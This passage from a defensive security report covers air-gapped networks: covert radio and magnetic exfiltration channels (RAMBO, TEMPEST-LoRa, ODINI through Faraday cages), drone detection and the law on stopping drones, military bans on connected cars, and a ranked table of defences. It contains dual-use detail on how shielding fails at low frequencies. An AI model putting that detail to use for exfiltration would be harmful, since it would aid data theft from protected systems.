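Defending against radio signals takes more space. Guri recommends keeping receivers at least several metres from an air-gapped computer, in line with American and NATO standards that divide buildings into zones. RAMBO has a range of seven metres, so the zone around the computer would cover about 150 square metres, roughly one large office. TEMPEST-LoRa's longest range is 132 metres, which would require a zone of 5.5 hectares. An army base may have that much land, but the zone around a bank in a city centre would include neighbouring offices.

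Software defences work less well than keeping possible receivers at a distance from isolated computers. Guri found that programs watching for suspicious memory activity raised many false alarms, because hundreds of ordinary processes use the memory all the time. The signal also got out when the malware ran inside a virtual machine, with fewer than 1% of the bits wrong.

### ODINI and the limits of a metal enclosure

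A Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The waves create currents in the metal that largely cancel the waves. Guri reports that copper one millimetre thick effectively blocked RAMBO's signal, but considers such enclosures too expensive for wide use.

How well a metal sheet blocks electromagnetic waves depends on their frequency. A wave entering copper falls to about 37% of its strength over a distance called the skin depth. In millimetres, this is roughly 66 divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. At two billion hertz, close to RAMBO's frequencies, the skin depth is about 0.0015 millimetres, so a one-millimetre sheet is nearly 700 skin depths thick. At 50 hertz the skin depth is 9.3 millimetres, so the same sheet is about a ninth of one skin depth thick.

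Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018), in *ODINI*, used this weakness to send a signal out of a shielded computer. Their malware makes the processor alternate between heavy load and idling, so the current in the computer's power wires and the magnetic field around them rise and fall. They calculated that metal boxes with walls up to three millimetres thick weaken fields below 50 hertz by at most five decibels, leaving at least 56% of the field's strength. They then put a desktop computer in a Faraday cage, made it transmit at 4.7 hertz, and detected the signal with a magnetic sensor one metre away. The signal measured 0.014 millitesla, against background noise of less than 0.008 millitesla.

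The caged test shows that the signal escapes, but not how much data it could carry. Guri and colleagues measured data rates separately and do not mention a cage in those tests. At one metre they reached one bit a second, with 0 to 20% of the bits wrong, depending on the computer. Sending a 4,096-bit key at that speed would take 68 minutes, not counting any repeats to correct errors. The top speed of 40 bits a second worked only within a few centimetres.

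A drone outside the building would be useless as a receiver because the field weakens with the cube of the distance. At ten metres, the signal would be 1,000 times weaker than at one metre and nearly 600 times weaker than the noise in the test. The danger comes from a sensor hidden near the cage.

Distance is therefore a better defence than thicker walls. Special magnetic alloys work better than copper, but a magnetically shielded room is expensive and weighs several tonnes. A commercial field generator could drown out the signal because its field is hundreds of times stronger than the processor's, but Guri and colleagues again list cost as a drawback. Most owners would do better to ban phones, watches and other electronics near the cage and to search the room from time to time. These measures also help against RAMBO and ultrasound, but an insider who hid a sensor well would still evade them.

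### Detecting drones, and the law on stopping them

Sites usually detect drones with a combination of radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones. Radar works in the dark but can mistake birds for small drones. A radio receiver can often identify the drone's model and sometimes locate its pilot, but it picks up nothing from a drone that flies itself without transmitting or is controlled through an optical fibre. Cameras help guards confirm a detection if the view is clear. In the United States, most drones must also broadcast their identity and position, which helps guards rule out law-abiding pilots, but a spy can use a drone that doesn't broadcast.

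Even a system that detects every drone gives guards little help in identifying a hostile one. Suppose ten drones a day pass near a site and one in 10,000 is hostile. The guards would see one hostile drone every 1,000 days on average, among nearly 10,000 harmless ones. They would also have little time to react, since a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers the last kilometre in 67 seconds.

Most owners are not allowed to bring the drone down. American law treats drones as aircraft, so damaging one in flight can be a federal crime. Operating a jammer privately is also illegal, and taking over the drone's controls may break computer-crime law. Congress has authorised certain federal departments, including Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice, to stop drones, and in December 2025 it extended that authority to state and local police with federal training. A private electricity company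 doesn't have this authority and has to call an agency that does. Detecting drones can also be legally risky, because a receiver that reads the contents of a drone's signals may break wiretapping law, though radar and cameras generally don't. In Britain, unauthorised jamming is an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act.

These limits are reasonable because a jammer can also disrupt emergency radios and the satellite navigation of passing aircraft, and a drone that loses its link may fall on someone.

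The owner can lawfully take several measures that need no contact with the drone. When the alarm sounds, staff can close the blinds and switch off any wireless equipment that the site can do without for ten minutes. Afterwards someone should check the roof, where the financial firm's staff found two drones in 2022. Anyone who finds a drone there should photograph it and call the police, but should not plug it in.

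### Cars at the gate

Several armed forces now restrict cars at their bases, mainly because of what the cars might record. Poland's rule is the most clearly confirmed. Notes from Poland's *Poland bans Chinese cars from military bases and personnel from connecting phones* (2026) reports that the general staff barred Chinese-made vehicles from all secure military sites in February 2026. A spokesman, Marek Pietrzak, cited a risk analysis about the "uncontrolled acquisition and use of data" by cars' digital systems. The military also banned staff from connecting work phones to Chinese-made cars. Other private cars that can record position, images or sound may enter the sites only with those functions disabled.

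Despite Poland's ban, Chinese-made cars may still enter military sites if specified functions are disabled and the site's other safeguards are in place, according to the Reuters report *Poland bars Chinese-made cars from military sites over data security fears* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

Israel's experience suggests that disabling functions is hard to rely on. In 2022 its army began leasing Chinese-made Chery cars to officers with large families, after the defence ministry "sterilised" the cars' media systems. Calcalist's *IDF to remove hundreds of Chinese-made vehicles over espionage fears* reports that the ministry later found these measures insufficient and began collecting about 600 of the cars. The New Arab's *Israeli army to confiscate Chinese cars used by officers amid data fears*, citing the newspaper Haaretz, says the army could not rule out that the altered cars were still gathering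 information. The Jewish Chronicle puts the number nearer 700 and says the chief of staff signed the order after security agencies warned of leaks. It also reports that nobody has conclusively proved any spying and that the Chinese embassy called the concerns "groundless speculation and lies".

The army had already barred Chinese-made cars from its bases in August 2025, according to Israel's Army Radio. Army spokespeople said only that it was examining smart vehicles, and later declined to discuss the recall. The ban is well reported, but the army has not confirmed its details. It also had gaps. Military police were still patrolling the army's headquarters compound in electric cars from MG, another Chinese-made brand, according to Calcalist.

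In a written answer to Parliament, the British defence minister Lord Coaker said there were no central restrictions on Chinese-made vehicles but that some sites might have stricter rules, which he would not describe (Parallel Parliament, *China*, 2025). Another minister repeated this in February 2026 and said the government looked at all vehicles, not only Chinese ones (Parallel Parliament, *British Military Equipment*, 2026).

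The reports about particular British sites rest on unnamed sources:

- Staff at RAF Wyton, an intelligence base, had to park cars with Chinese components at least two miles away, according to Auto Express' *Chinese EVs banned from UK military sites over spying concerns*. The stated fear was that sensors and satellite navigation could record the surroundings and track people. The ministry did not deny the report.
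- The Special Boat Service, a naval special forces unit, barred Chinese-made electric cars from its headquarters in Dorset and turned away a soldier in a Chinese-made Volvo. 張 (2026), in *防北京密蒐軍情 英特種部隊基地禁中國電動車*, relays this from the Daily Telegraph, along with the ministry's reply that base commanders set their own rules.

Antena 3's *Interziceți mașinile chinezești care pot spiona Marea Britanie* reports that in November 2026 a House of Commons committee asked the government to keep Chinese connected cars out of sensitive areas.

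Germany also lets local security officers decide whether to stop a connected car, whatever its make, according to Fakti.bg's *Germany Restricts Chinese Cars at Military Facilities*. The American air base at Kadena in Japan went further in October 2026 and turned away every BYD, including taxis and delivery vehicles. A spokesperson called the cars an "unacceptable and unmitigable risk", but there is no evidence of a BYD gathering intelligence there, according to IBTimes UK's *US Air Force Bans Even Privately Owned BYD Cars From Japan Base*. China similarly banned cars made by the American company Tesla from military housing in 2021, citing concerns about their cameras. Al Arabiya's *China bans Elon Musk’s Tesla cars from military housing, cites camera concerns* (2021) attributes this to two people who had seen the military's notices.

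The closest thing to public evidence is a case reported in Deutschlandfunk's *Bundeswehr will keine chinesischen Drohnen mehr bei Übungen nutzen* (2026), in which the Norwegian armed forces found during an exercise that Chinese-made hire cars had made recordings. The article does not report whether the recordings left the cars, and a car with parking cameras may record its surroundings in normal use.

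A parking rule protects a closed network from a car used as a relay, because a radio signal from a car is about 1,000 times weaker at two miles (3.2 kilometres) than at 100 metres. But the rule does little to hide who works at the base, because a car that stops on the same country road every weekday still reveals where its driver works. Rules that cover only certain brands also miss the cameras in other cars. The Polish and German approach, which judges a car by what it can record, fits the stated danger better, but guards must be able to recognise the recording equipment.

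### Which measures to buy first

The defences below are ranked first by the share of recorded attacks they address, then by cost. The recorded attacks are the 17 toolsets documented by ESET, all of which crossed the air gap on USB drives. The ranking uses toolsets because nobody has published a full count of breaches, though one toolset may have entered many networks.

| Rank | Measure | ESET's 17 toolsets | Cost |
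|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked ports and organisation-owned drives only | Up to 17 | Low |
| 2 | Scanning station that copies only the needed files | Probably most | Low to moderate |
| 3 | Data diode in place of drives | Up to 17 | High |
| 4 | Removing wireless parts, covering lights and windows | 0 | Very low |
| 5 | Separate bench for returning vehicles | 0 | Low, rising with the number of flights |
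| 6 | Parking rules for cars | 0 | Low, but unpopular |
| 7 | Drone detection | 0 | High |
| 8 | Shielded rooms | 0 | Very high |

The zeros and the route behind the first three rows come from the record. Everything else in the table, including the whole cost column, is judgement. The figure "up to 17" depends on staff obeying the rules and attackers not switching to another method. The diode ranks third despite its high score because it costs far more than glue and only helps if it replaces the drives. The scanning station ranks above the diode partly on the assumption that the station would recognise malware or leave it behind in most cases, which nobody has tested against the 17 toolsets.

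The last five are ordered almost entirely by cost. An organisation that flies its own drones over hostile territory should move the bench up to second, because the malware at Creech was probably carried on the portable drives used for the drones' maps and videos.

A closed network with radio links needs its defences applied in a different order, because an attacker outside the fence can try the radio without help from the staff. The owner should first remove unneeded links, then encrypt and authenticate the rest, and only then glue ports shut.
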